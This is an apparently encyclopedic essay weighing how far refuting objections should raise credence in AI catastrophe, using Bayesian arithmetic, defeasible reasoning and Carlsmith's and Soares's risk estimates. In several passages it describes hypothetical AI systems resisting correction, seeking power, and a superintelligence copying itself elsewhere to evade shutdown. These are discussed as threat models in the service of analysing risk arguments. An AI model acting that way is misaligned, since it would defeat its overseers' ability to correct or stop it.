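# Whether refuting objections one by one should raise credence in AI catastrophe

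## Arguing for AI risk by answering objections

People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause a catastrophe often argue by collecting doubters' objections and replying to each one, expecting belief in the danger to rise with every reply. Researchers do this in surveys and philosophy papers, and campaigners do it on their websites. "AI catastrophe" here means AI causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, though writers define it differently. An objection is any reason to doubt the claim that AI will probably, or quite possibly, cause such an event.

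The chance of AI catastrophe can't be estimated by counting past cases, and prominent researchers disagree widely about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

### The basic argument

The argument that the objections attack comes in several versions. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets it out in three parts, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* uses four steps, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, take five. Merged and put plainly, it runs as follows:

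1. People will build AI systems that outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work. This may happen fast, if AI systems help to improve their successors.
2. Many of these systems will be agents, meaning that they will pursue goals without someone directing each move.
3. Their goals will conflict with human welfare, because nobody knows how to specify what people want or how to make a trained system adopt a chosen goal.
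4. Whatever its final goal, a system is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gains resources. Such systems will therefore tend to resist correction and seek power.
5. Systems far more capable than people will win the conflict that follows, and humanity will die out or lose control for good.

The usual illustration of a badly specified goal is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" is the claim that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

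Swoboda and colleagues distinguish this pathway from accidents and deliberate misuse, such as a small group designing a pathogen with AI's help. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add organisational failure and competition between developers, and warn that evidence for one step does not automatically support a whole pathway. Grace wrote down the basic argument to look for weaknesses in it. One is in the third step, since AI may learn human values about as accurately as image generators have learned human faces, and small errors may do little harm.

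### The common objections

Five objections recur in this literature. One is that AI will plateau: progress will stall before machines become dangerous, or the dangerous machines are centuries away. Another is that people can switch a dangerous system off. Eric Schmidt, then Alphabet's chairman, asked in 2016 whether humans would not notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt was warning of existential risk too, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, though mainly from malicious use.)

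A third objection is that AI will have good values. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects versions of this objection, including a comparison with dogs, which humans bred to serve them. The paper also records the hope that society will react in time, because AI systems will fail in small ways before they fail in large ones and governments will regulate them as they have regulated other technologies. The last objection is that the world has never ended, despite prophecies that it would, and that the benefits of technology have so far outweighed the harms.

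This last objection gives a reason to distrust arguments of the same general kind as the basic argument, rather than disputing any particular step of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, used this distinction in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), its reply to a sceptical talk by the writer Maciej Cegłowski. The reply paraphrases 22 critiques and addresses them in turn. Eleven are "inside-view" critiques about the steps of the argument, and eleven are "outside-view" critiques about how the argument and its proponents look from a distance.

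Each of the other four objections describes a route to safety, a future in which AI causes no catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) classifies such routes. In one story, powerful AI systems don't destroy humanity because their goals prevent it. In another, people reliably detect and disable the systems that have destructive goals.

### What the replies claim to establish

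The method is as old as the debate about machine intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a computer answering typed questions could pass for a human. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the computer from the human after five minutes of questioning. He then devoted nearly half the paper to nine objections and his replies.

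Turing's answer to the mathematical objection is typical. Gödel's theorem and related results show that for any given machine there are questions it cannot answer correctly. Turing replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. To people who said that no machine would ever fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream or do something really new, he replied that they usually offered no support for the claim and were probably generalising from the clumsy, single-purpose machines they had seen. Replies like these remove a reason to deny that machines can think without giving any reason to believe that they can, as Turing knew. He told his readers that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and that otherwise he would not have taken such pains over the fallacies of the other side. Instead he offered two analogies, which he called "recitations tending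 to produce belief". He thought the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. His friend Robin Gandy later recalled that the paper "was intended not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda".

The objections an author takes seriously also depend on when the author is writing. Turing listed the argument from telepathy as a strong objection. He thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and he suggested running the test in a "telepathy-proof room".

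Modern writers on AI risk differ widely in what they say their replies to objections achieve. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy claim the most. They classify objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", and rebut each one. To the objection that there is plenty of time, they reply that safety research may take even longer, and that waiting is like buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. They answer those who trust regulation by citing how badly laws have done against hacking, computer viruses and spam. To the point that the world has never ended before, they reply that the present pace of technological change has no precedent. They conclude that unmitigated scepticism is itself a threat to humanity's long-term flourishing, and urge readers to address instances of it "head-on" wherever they appear.

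People who write these rebuttals openly hope to change minds. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, the forerunner of the survey, ends with suggestions for reducing scepticism, at least among AI researchers. The campaign group PauseAI condensed the survey into six objections with a reply to each, and PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* concludes that the sceptics' arguments "generally exhibit flawed reasoning". But a scheme that sorts objections by type of mistake has no category for sound ones, so that conclusion was settled before any objection was sorted. Some of the replies are also weak. The survey suggests asking people who doubt that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is possible to prove that it could never arise, which shifts the burden of proof without addressing their doubt.

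The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues for a much weaker conclusion. In 2024, while chairing an international scientific report on AI safety, he published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, an essay that replies to thirteen groups of objectors. He argues that the basic case for danger is compelling and the stakes are enormous, so people should have very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about. He thinks the "no worry" arguments fall short of that standard "by a lot". He does not argue that catastrophe is likely, so a reader could accept every reply in the essay and still think it improbable. The size of the probability matters little to him as long as it is not tiny. In response to the charge that worrying about AI is a version of Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake swamps any probability however small, he cites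 a survey in which the median AI researcher put 5% on extinction-level harm.

Several of Bengio's thirteen groups do not deny the danger. Some think treaties will fail, or that China will pull ahead if the West slows down, or that talk of extinction distracts from present harms to human rights. These are views about what to do or what to discuss. Answering them may change someone's politics, but it gives no reason to think AI catastrophe more probable. Including them can make a long list of refuted objections look like a stronger case than it is.

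Swoboda and colleagues show the same mixture on a smaller scale. They chose the three arguments they judged most popular in the media, rewrote each as numbered premises with a conclusion, and tested the premises:

- The Distraction Argument holds that talk of existential risk diverts attention from the harms AI does today. They find little evidence that it has: interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, and politicians have gone on legislating about current problems such as deepfakes.
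- The Argument from Human Frailty holds that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as recklessness. Since society has reason to tackle those failings anyway, it need not spend much on studying AI takeover. They answer that finding out which failings matter may itself require studying takeover. And if every possible harm counts as a human failing in the end, the premise is trivially true and gives no guidance.
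- The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument holds that humanity will have several chances to stop, from declining to build a superintelligence to shutting one down.

Only the argument about checkpoints bears directly on how probable a catastrophe is. Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before a superintelligence exists and those after. They argue that a superintelligence would foresee a shutdown and copy itself elsewhere. This is a fair answer to an objector who has already granted superintelligence, but it is persuasive mostly because a superintelligence is defined as greatly superior to humans in virtually every domain, including planning and persuasion. Before one exists, people would have to recognise the danger and cooperate to avoid it. As evidence that this is hard, they point out that AI models have shown abilities their developers did not predict, and that no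 leading laboratory joined the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. This makes successful intervention look harder but does not show that it will fail. The paper is suitably modest in concluding that the three arguments "fall short of providing compelling reasons" to discount existential risk or give it lower priority, and that other arguments may do better.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) is even more careful. It answers the two objections to the takeover argument that its authors find strongest, then claims only that the argument is credible given current research, because there may be objections nobody has developed yet.

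### Credence and Bayes' rule

To say how far any of these replies should move a reader, one needs a measure of belief. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule states how a credence should change when evidence arrives, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. The rule is then:

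odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a homeowner has a credence of 0.2 that a pipe above the kitchen is leaking, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then a damp patch appears on the ceiling. The probability of such a patch is 0.6 if the pipe is leaking and 0.1 if it isn't, since steam from cooking might also produce one. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.1, which is 6. Multiplying the odds by 6 gives 6 to 4, so the credence rises to 6/10, or 0.6. If the patch were equally probable with or without a leak, the ratio would be 1 and the credence would stay at 0.2, even if the patch looked alarming.

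If a second patch appears next to the first, the homeowner multiplies the odds again, but by a ratio that takes the first patch into account. Steam that caused the first patch may well have caused the second too. If the second patch was nearly certain to follow the first whether or not there was a leak, its ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The number of signs is therefore a poor guide to how far a credence should move, and so is the number of refuted objections.

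It also matters whether an argument is conjunctive, meaning that its conclusion needs all of several conditions to hold, or disjunctive, meaning that any one of them is enough. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy report the objection that AI becomes an existential threat only after a long series of ifs, and that the failure of any one of them "would negate the apocalypse", which would make the case for AI risk conjunctive. They answer that AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. Both points could be true even if one of the conditions fails.

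### Two separate questions

Arguing for AI risk by answering objections relies on two assumptions. The first is normative, that refuting an objection, or a whole list of them, should raise a reasonable person's credence in AI catastrophe by a worthwhile amount. Whether it should do so depends on the likelihood ratio, the structure of the argument, and who chose the objections and how. The second is empirical, that people doubt AI catastrophe because of the objections they state, and so will doubt it less once those objections are refuted. Either assumption can fail without the other. Someone may be unmoved by a reply that should raise their credence, or may be persuaded of more than the reply shows.

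Turing had misgivings about the empirical assumption. One of the nine objections he considered was that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. He thought this did not need refuting and that "consolation would be more appropriate". He also suspected that people who listed things a machine could never do were often making a disguised objection that machines lack consciousness. If someone describes a method by which a machine could do one of those things, he wrote, they will not be much impressed, because they consider any mechanical method "rather base". Bengio similarly writes that many of his critics' arguments are really "intuitions of people who feel certain that there is no danger".

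These impressions come from men who were arguing with the people they describe, so they deserve little weight. Transcripts of what sceptics say cannot settle the matter either. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) extracted the arguments for optimism and pessimism about AI from hundreds of podcast conversations, and caution that the reasoning a speaker expresses "need not coincide with the private reasoning that produced an opinion".

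## What refuting a single objection should do to a credence

A reply that shows only that an objection gives no good reason for its conclusion can at best return a reader's credence in AI catastrophe to where it stood before anyone objected. A reply can raise the credence above that level if it shows that the conclusion is false.

### Undercutting and eliminating refutations

The distinction comes from the study of defeasible reasoning, which makes a conclusion reasonable without guaranteeing it, so that new information can overturn it. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, calls such information a defeater. In his example, someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells them that some are not. Herbert's statement is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion is false. Then Simon,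 whom they consider very reliable, tells them that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's statement is an undercutting defeater. It removes their reason to believe Herbert without giving them any reason to think he is wrong, since an incompetent ornithologist may still be right by accident.

Pollock holds that Simon's remark should reinstate the original conclusion. *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* (Koons 2021) states this rule formally, so that a conclusion stands if its supports stand and every defeater against it has failed. But the conclusion has no more support than it had at the start, because Simon's remark did not add any white swans to the ones that were the only evidence for it.

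Replies to objections about AI risk work in the same way. An undercutting refutation is a reply that shows an objection gives no good reason for its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. This is slightly broader than Pollock's term because it includes replies that show that one of the objection's premises is false. An eliminating refutation is a reply or event that shows that the objection's conclusion is false.

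LeCun, for example, argues that the urge to dominate is a social phenomenon that does not come with intelligence. *Against AI As An Existential Risk* (Birnbaum, 2024) includes this in a collection of the best arguments against the danger. A commenter replied that it ignores instrumental convergence, the idea that a system might seek power as a means to some other goal. If that is correct, the lack of an urge to dominate is not enough to make AI safe. But the reply does not show that AI systems will seek power, and they may still be harmless, just as Herbert may be right about swans. To eliminate the objection, someone would have to show that powerful AI systems will try to gain power over people.

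Most published replies claim only to undercut the objections they address. Swoboda and colleagues, for instance, leave open whether the risk is small. The same commenter was equally careful, writing that the failure of the collected arguments did not make disaster certain and meant only that there were "no existing arguments for it being unlikely".

### Giving back what the objection took away

Pollock's theory deals with whether to accept a conclusion, and Bayes' rule extends the point to degrees of belief. Suppose a reader has a credence of 10% in AI catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. She hears an objection and judges that the facts it cites are half as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1/2, so her odds fall to 1 to 18 and her credence to 1/19, or 5.3%. Then she hears a reply that completely convinces her that those facts are equally probable either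 way. The ratio is now 1, so her odds return to 1 to 9 and her credence to 10%.

The reply nearly doubled her credence, so it may feel like a strong argument for the danger, but her credence is only back to what it was before the objection.

A second reader, also at 10%, never gave the objection any weight. The reply should not change his credence, because the objection never lowered it. His credence should also stay at 10% after he reads a web page that states an objection and refutes it in the next line.

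A third reader also starts at 10%, but her credence already reflects the objection. Refuting it removes a likelihood ratio of 1/2, which doubles her odds from 1:9 to 2:9, so her credence should rise to 18.2%. The same reply should therefore raise her credence by eight percentage points and leave the second reader's unchanged. To predict what a reply will achieve, a campaigner needs to know how much the objection was lowering the listener's credence, and cannot work that out from the listener's current credence.

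Few replies are completely convincing. If the first reader is only 80% sure that the reply succeeds, her new credence is an average of the two possibilities, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5.3% = 9.1%

So she returns to about 9%. If someone later refutes the reply, the objection counts again and she goes back to 5.3%.

Objections can themselves be undercutting. Grace describes some of her objections as "gaps" in the basic argument, and says they may be fillable and that somebody may already have filled them. Such an objection can remove only the credence the argument added. If the basic argument had raised a reader's credence from 4% to 10%, a fatal gap would lower it to 4%, not to zero, and filling the gap would return it to 10%.

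### Refutations that raise a credence above its starting point

An eliminating refutation works differently because it rules out a route to safety. Suppose a reader gives 10% to catastrophe, 30% to AI progress stalling before machines become dangerous, and 60% to all other routes to safety. She then becomes convinced that progress will not stall. The remaining possibilities had 70% of her credence, including the 10% for catastrophe, so her credence in catastrophe rises to 10/70, or about 14.3%.

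Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If a catastrophe is coming, progress certainly won't stall first. If no catastrophe is coming, the probability that progress won't stall is 60/90, or 2/3. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 2/3, or 1.5, which raises her odds of catastrophe from 1:9 to 1:6.

Most of the closed route's probability goes to the other routes to safety. They rise from 60% to 85.7%, gaining almost 26 of the 30 points, and catastrophe gains the other four. This assumes that the news about progress has no bearing on the other routes. If faster progress also left people less time to learn how to control AI systems, the credence in catastrophe should rise further.

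The size of the rise also depends on how much probability the route held for that particular person. Closing a route that held 5% would move the reader from 10% to only 10.5%, whereas closing one that held 60% would move her to 25%. Someone who never expected progress to stall learns almost nothing from the news that it hasn't. (Closing many routes at once can do much more, but then the routes that nobody has listed become important.)

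A reply can also contradict an objection's conclusion without eliminating it. In another of Pollock's examples, two people sit in a windowless room. Jones comes in and says it is raining, and then Smith, who is just as reliable, says it isn't. Pollock thinks the two people in the room should form no belief about the weather. Similarly, if an objector cites one expert who expects AI progress to stall and the reply cites an equally good expert who does not, the two opinions cancel out. The reader goes back to her starting credence, as she would after an undercutting refutation.

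Some replies raise a credence because they contain new evidence for the danger. In *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, the philosopher Scott Aikin (2018) calls a reply "restoring" if it leaves a claim resting on its original evidence, and "reestablishing" if it supports the claim with something new. Suppose you believe a story because a witness told it to you, and then you hear that the witness had a motive to lie. If you learn that your informant had confused the witness with someone else, your original reason is restored. If more credible witnesses tell the same story, they reestablish the story.

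Replies about AI risk often answer an objection and supply new evidence at the same time. Swoboda and colleagues cite the unpredicted abilities of AI models against the checkpoints argument, and those abilities may be some evidence of danger even to a person who has never heard that argument. This evidence has its own likelihood ratio and should count only once.

The same reason can serve both as a premise and as a reply to an objection, so it is easy to count it twice. Finocchiaro, in *Dialectics, Evaluation, and Argument*, points out that an arguer can always turn a reason for a thesis into a criticism of its rivals, and suggests that only criticisms independent of the original reasons add anything new. For example, a common reply to the objection that AI will have good values is that nobody knows how to specify what people want, but this is already part of the third step of the basic argument.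 A reader who accepted that step has already counted the point, so hearing it again as a refutation should not change her credence.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Unlike the readers considered so far, real readers usually have expectations about whether a good reply exists. Probability theory limits how much their credence can change when a reply they expected arrives.

Let H be the claim that an AI catastrophe will happen, and let E be the discovery that some objection has a good reply. H can be true along with E or without it, so:

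P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side is an average of the two credences a person might end up with, weighted by how probable they think each outcome is, and it must equal the credence they have now. This is a case of the law of iterated expectations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, named it "conservation of expected evidence" and concludes in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that nobody can plan to become more confident. A person can look for evidence that tests a belief, but if one result would raise their credence, the opposite result must lower it.

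Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches take care to seem virtuous. At least one of these inferences must be wrong.

Now take a reader at 10% who hears an objection and is 90% sure that a good reply exists. If there were none, she would fall to 1%. Writing x for her credence after she finds the reply:

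10% = 0.9 × x + 0.1 × 1%

This gives x = 11%. The reply raises her credence by one percentage point, whereas finding no reply would have lowered it by nine. If she had been only 50% sure that a reply existed, the same reply would have raised her credence to 19%. A reply should therefore raise credence most among people who doubted that there was one, and very little among those who have read enough of the debate to expect it.

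The rule also applies to the people who write the replies. Some advocates treat an objection they cannot yet answer as a problem to solve later and leave their credence unchanged. If they would not have lowered their credence after failing to find an answer, they cannot raise it when they find one.

The rule also limits how often the restoration described earlier can happen. The first reader's credence fell from 10% to 5.3% and then returned to 10%. If, on hearing the objection, she had been 90% sure that a complete reply existed, her credence should never have fallen below 9%, because a 90% chance of returning to 10% contributes nine percentage points to her expected credence. Anyone whose credence falls to 5.3%, and would return to 10% on hearing a complete reply, must think the chance of such a reply is no more than about 53%. An experienced reader should therefore lower her credence only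 slightly when she hears a new objection and raise it only slightly when somebody answers it.

Applying the rule to arguments involves some idealisation. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would already see every consequence of what they know, so they could learn nothing new from a reply that consisted purely of reasoning. Ordinary people can learn from such a reply, and the sums above treat the existence of a good reply as a fact they can be uncertain about.

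### Whether answering objections adds support or only discharges a duty

Argumentation theorists have debated a closely related question since the 1990s. The philosopher Ralph Johnson proposed that a full argument has a core of premises and a conclusion, plus a "dialectical tier" in which the arguer answers objections and deals with alternative positions. In *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (2002), he justifies this tier by the purpose of arguing, which is to persuade others rationally. People argue where there is controversy, so the audience will know of objections and reasons alone will not be enough. Johnson says the arguer must deal with the appropriate objections, state each one accurately and answer it adequately, but he admits to being in "uncharted territory" on which objections are appropriate.

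Johnson's critics deny that there is any such duty. Adler (2004), in *Shedding Dialectical Tiers*, argues that it would demand too much of arguers and damage the practice of argument. Aikin quotes him as saying that an arguer with good reason to think an objection fails may dismiss it without explaining why. Johnson even required replies to criticisms that the arguer knows to be misguided, which Ohler, in *A Dialectical Tier Within Reason*, calls "quite irrational" in one important sense of the word. Trudy Govier raised the problem of a regress: if every argument needs replies to objections, and every reply is an argument, the replies never end. In *Arguing Forever?*, she treats replies as supplementary arguments, separate from the main one, and thinks it unrealistic to expect anyone to answer every objection. Johnson replied that he had meant only the model case of an argument, not every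 argument.

Others have gone further than Johnson. On what Finocchiaro calls the "hyper dialectical" view, arguing for a conclusion consists entirely of defending it against objections. Finocchiaro held this view in a 1980 book on Galileo and names Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence as its emblem. John Stuart Mill gives the view some support. He wrote that on subjects such as morals and politics, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of dispelling the appearances that favour a different one, though he also noted that geometry needs no such replies. Finocchiaro eventually settled on the moderate position that an arguer may give reasons, answer objections or do both.

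Aikin's defence of Johnson explains much of this disagreement. He imagines a speaker who has excellent evidence for a claim and has known for years why certain worries about it are unimportant. Her listener has just thought of those worries. The speaker sees no point in discussing them, but the listener takes them seriously, and she looks dogmatic if she ignores them. He would not be rational to accept the claim until he sees why the worries fail.

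This fits the arithmetic above. The reply raises the credence of a listener who gave the objection weight, but it doesn't change the credence of the speaker, who never gave it any. Adler is right that the reply doesn't strengthen the speaker's own case, and Johnson is right that the listener needs to hear it.

The hyper-dialectical view does badly on the same test. An argument consisting only of undercutting refutations can raise a reader's credence at most to what it would have been without the objections. That may be enough if the claim was very plausible to begin with, but much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is about its initial plausibility, which no number of undercutting refutations can settle.

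### Whether a well-rebutted objection should leave a mark

If a reader is never quite certain of a reply, the objection should, it seems, keep some of its force. Birnbaum defended his collection on these grounds, writing that each argument, "even with a solid rebuttal", should still change people's probabilities because nobody is 100% sure of their counterarguments. He suspected that people are too quick to ignore an argument once they have a satisfying answer to it.

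The commenter who had answered LeCun's objection called this "technically true". He thought the remedy was to give each argument a credence. He considered LeCun's "99% invalidated", and thought an argument that weak probably did not belong in the collection.

The arithmetic supports them both. The reader in the earlier example starts at 10%, and the objection would lower her credence to 5.3% if it stood. If she is 80% sure of the reply, the objection lowers her credence by about one percentage point, which is worth keeping track of. If she is 99% sure, it lowers her credence by a twentieth of a point. Even an objection that would have taken her almost to zero could then lower it by no more than a tenth of a point, because 99% of 10% is 9.9%. The size of the drop therefore depends mostly on how far she trusts the reply, and Birnbaum's warning matters only if people trust replies more than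 they should.

By the same reasoning, a good rebuttal of an argument for AI catastrophe should lower credence in catastrophe slightly.

Birnbaum also thought that long exchanges about a single point should change people's beliefs very little, but the restoration rule doesn't support this. A sound reply on the fourth turn restores as much credence as one on the second. Long exchanges may make people less sure who is right, but that is a reason to examine the latest reply carefully rather than to stop listening after the first.

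By conservation of expected evidence, a reader who can foresee that hearing one more well-rebutted objection will lower her credence in catastrophe should lower it beforehand. Hearing the objection may then move her credence either way, and should raise it slightly if the objection is weaker than she expected. Guive argues in *Updating on Bad Arguments* that hearing a bad argument for a view is some evidence against the view if you thought you had a reasonable chance of hearing a good one. How much evidence it is depends on how good an objection the reader had reason to expect, and therefore on who chose it.

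## Conjunctive and disjunctive arguments: which side must win every exchange

The effect of refuting an objection also depends on the structure of the argument for AI catastrophe. If the argument is conjunctive, every step has to hold, so its defenders must win every exchange and a sceptic needs to win only one. If it is disjunctive, with several separate paths to catastrophe, the sceptic must block every path.

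### De Morgan's laws

Two rules of logic, which take their name from the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, explain the difference:

- "A and B" is false exactly when A is false or B is false.
- "A or B" is false exactly when A is false and B is false.

A flight needs fuel and a pilot, so it can't take off if either is missing. A burglar can come in through the door or the window, so the owner has to lock both.

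It follows that anyone who argues conjunctively for catastrophe gives the sceptic a disjunctive argument for safety, and vice versa.

One sound objection is enough to defeat a conjunctive argument, but only if it shows that a premise is false. An objection that weakens the support for a premise just makes the conclusion less probable. Defeating the argument doesn't refute its conclusion, since another argument may support it.

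### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made a well-known conjunctive estimate for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column below shows what his overall estimate would be if that premise were certain and the other figures stayed the same.

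| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Estimate if certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
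| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The estimate is the product of the six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. He never claimed much precision. Using low and high probabilities for the premises gave him results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He needs the sixth premise because he defines an existential catastrophe as a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity. If a permanent loss of human control counts as a catastrophe in itself, the first five premises are enough, and their probabilities multiply to 5.4%.

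Suppose a reader shares these figures, and an advocate answers her main objection to the third premise so well that she raises its probability from 40% to 80%. She has greatly changed her mind about one of the most disputed questions in the field, but her overall estimate only doubles, from 5.1% to 10.3%. If she instead became certain of the first premise, her estimate would rise to just 7.9%. Certainty about the first, second, fourth and sixth premises together would raise it to only 16%, because the other two are at 40% each.

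Replies also compound. If a second reply doubled the probability of the fifth premise as well, her estimate would rise from 10.3% to 20.6%, twice the gain in percentage points from the first reply. An advocate whose early replies seem to achieve little may therefore be making progress, if they really do make the premises more probable.

### Several paths to catastrophe

Now take a reader who sees three independent paths to catastrophe and gives each 5%. They might be a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, an engineered pathogen and an accident with automated weapons. The chance of escaping all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, so the chance of catastrophe is 14.3%. If a reply to an objection raises one path from 5% to 10%, the total becomes:

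1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 18.8%

The reply doubled the probability of one path and added four and a half percentage points to the total. An objection that ruled out one path would lower the total from 14.3% to 9.8%, leaving most of the danger in place. But a single very probable path is enough to make catastrophe likely. Raising one of the three to 50% would bring the total to 54.9%, and the total would still be 50% if the sceptic ruled out the other two.

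These sums assume that the paths are independent. If no two of them could happen together, the total would be 15%, and if all three always happened together, it would be only 5%. Measures taken against one path can also affect the others. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that some dangers are reasons to restrict access to powerful models and to AI research, whereas the danger that a few people will hold too much power is a reason to spread AI widely. A sceptic who relies on strict controls to block one path may therefore have made another more likely, and has to show that both would be blocked in the same future.

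### Soares's case for disjunctive risk

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith's report as its example of a conjunctive model and Nate Soares's work as its example of a disjunctive one. Soares works at MIRI and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky.

Soares also reaches a high probability using Carlsmith's format, so a conjunctive argument doesn't have to end in a small one. In an appendix, Carlsmith cut the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. They mainly disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether unsafe ones would overpower humanity. Their disagreement about when the technology will arrive accounts for little of the gap.

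In 2022 Soares explained why he puts the chance of ruin above 90% within our lifetimes. People had told him that he seemed to expect humanity to hit the narrow target of catastrophe by a long chain of bad luck. He answered that survival is the narrow target, because a great many things have to go right:

- The state of the world has to allow a rescue. There must be a workable way to use powerful AI to prevent disaster, a leading organisation that accepts it and has time to carry it out, and governments that do not get in the way.
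- Researchers have to foresee every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it, often without having the finished system to study.
- The organisation that builds the system has to care about the right problems, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and keep its technology from leaking.

If failure at any of these points brings catastrophe, the case for danger is disjunctive and the case for survival is conjunctive, so the optimist now has to win every exchange. The forecaster Eli Lifland raises a related worry about Carlsmith's report in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that asking how humanity might avoid catastrophe, instead of how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, may lower everyone's estimates of the risk.

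A long list of requirements can mislead as well, because the requirements are correlated. Suppose survival needs three things to go right and each has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of survival is 12.5%. But suppose they all depend on whether humanity handles AI competently, which has a probability of 40%. If it does, each requirement has a 95% chance of being met, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each still has a 50% chance overall, since 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.5. The chance of survival, however, is now:

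0.4 × 0.95³ + 0.6 × 0.20³ = 34.8%

That is almost three times as high, with no change to the probability of any single requirement. Soares accepts that however many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He is pessimistic because he thinks that chance is small, and he cites the American government's handling of COVID-19. The list contributes much less to his conclusion than its length suggests, so a sceptic would do better to argue about competence than to go through the entries one by one.

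As a commenter objected, his argument also assumes that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, a premise missing from the list. If a failure were lethal only half the time, an 87.5% chance of at least one failure would give a 44% chance of catastrophe. The argument is then partly disjunctive, because things could go wrong in any of several ways, and partly conjunctive, because a failure must also be fatal to cause catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* treats such mixtures as the realistic case and purely conjunctive or disjunctive models as simplifications.

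Advocates of the disjunctive view can also overrate their own replies. One critic complained that they ask for a reason things might go well, offer a counterargument that may be anywhere from wrong to very compelling, and then act as though this entitles them to assign the maximum probability to doom. A reply that lowers the chance of meeting some requirement from 50% to 30% is substantial, but it does not show that the requirement will go unmet.

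### The multiple-stage fallacy

Many people at MIRI distrust the method behind estimates like Carlsmith's. Yudkowsky describes the mistake they have in mind in *The multiple stage fallacy*. Someone lists the stages an event must pass through, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. He objects that this can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happen.

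His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which comes to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 74%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference article on the idea, allows that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015. Silver's error was to think that a candidate who had survived four stages would still have no better than an even chance at each of the last two.

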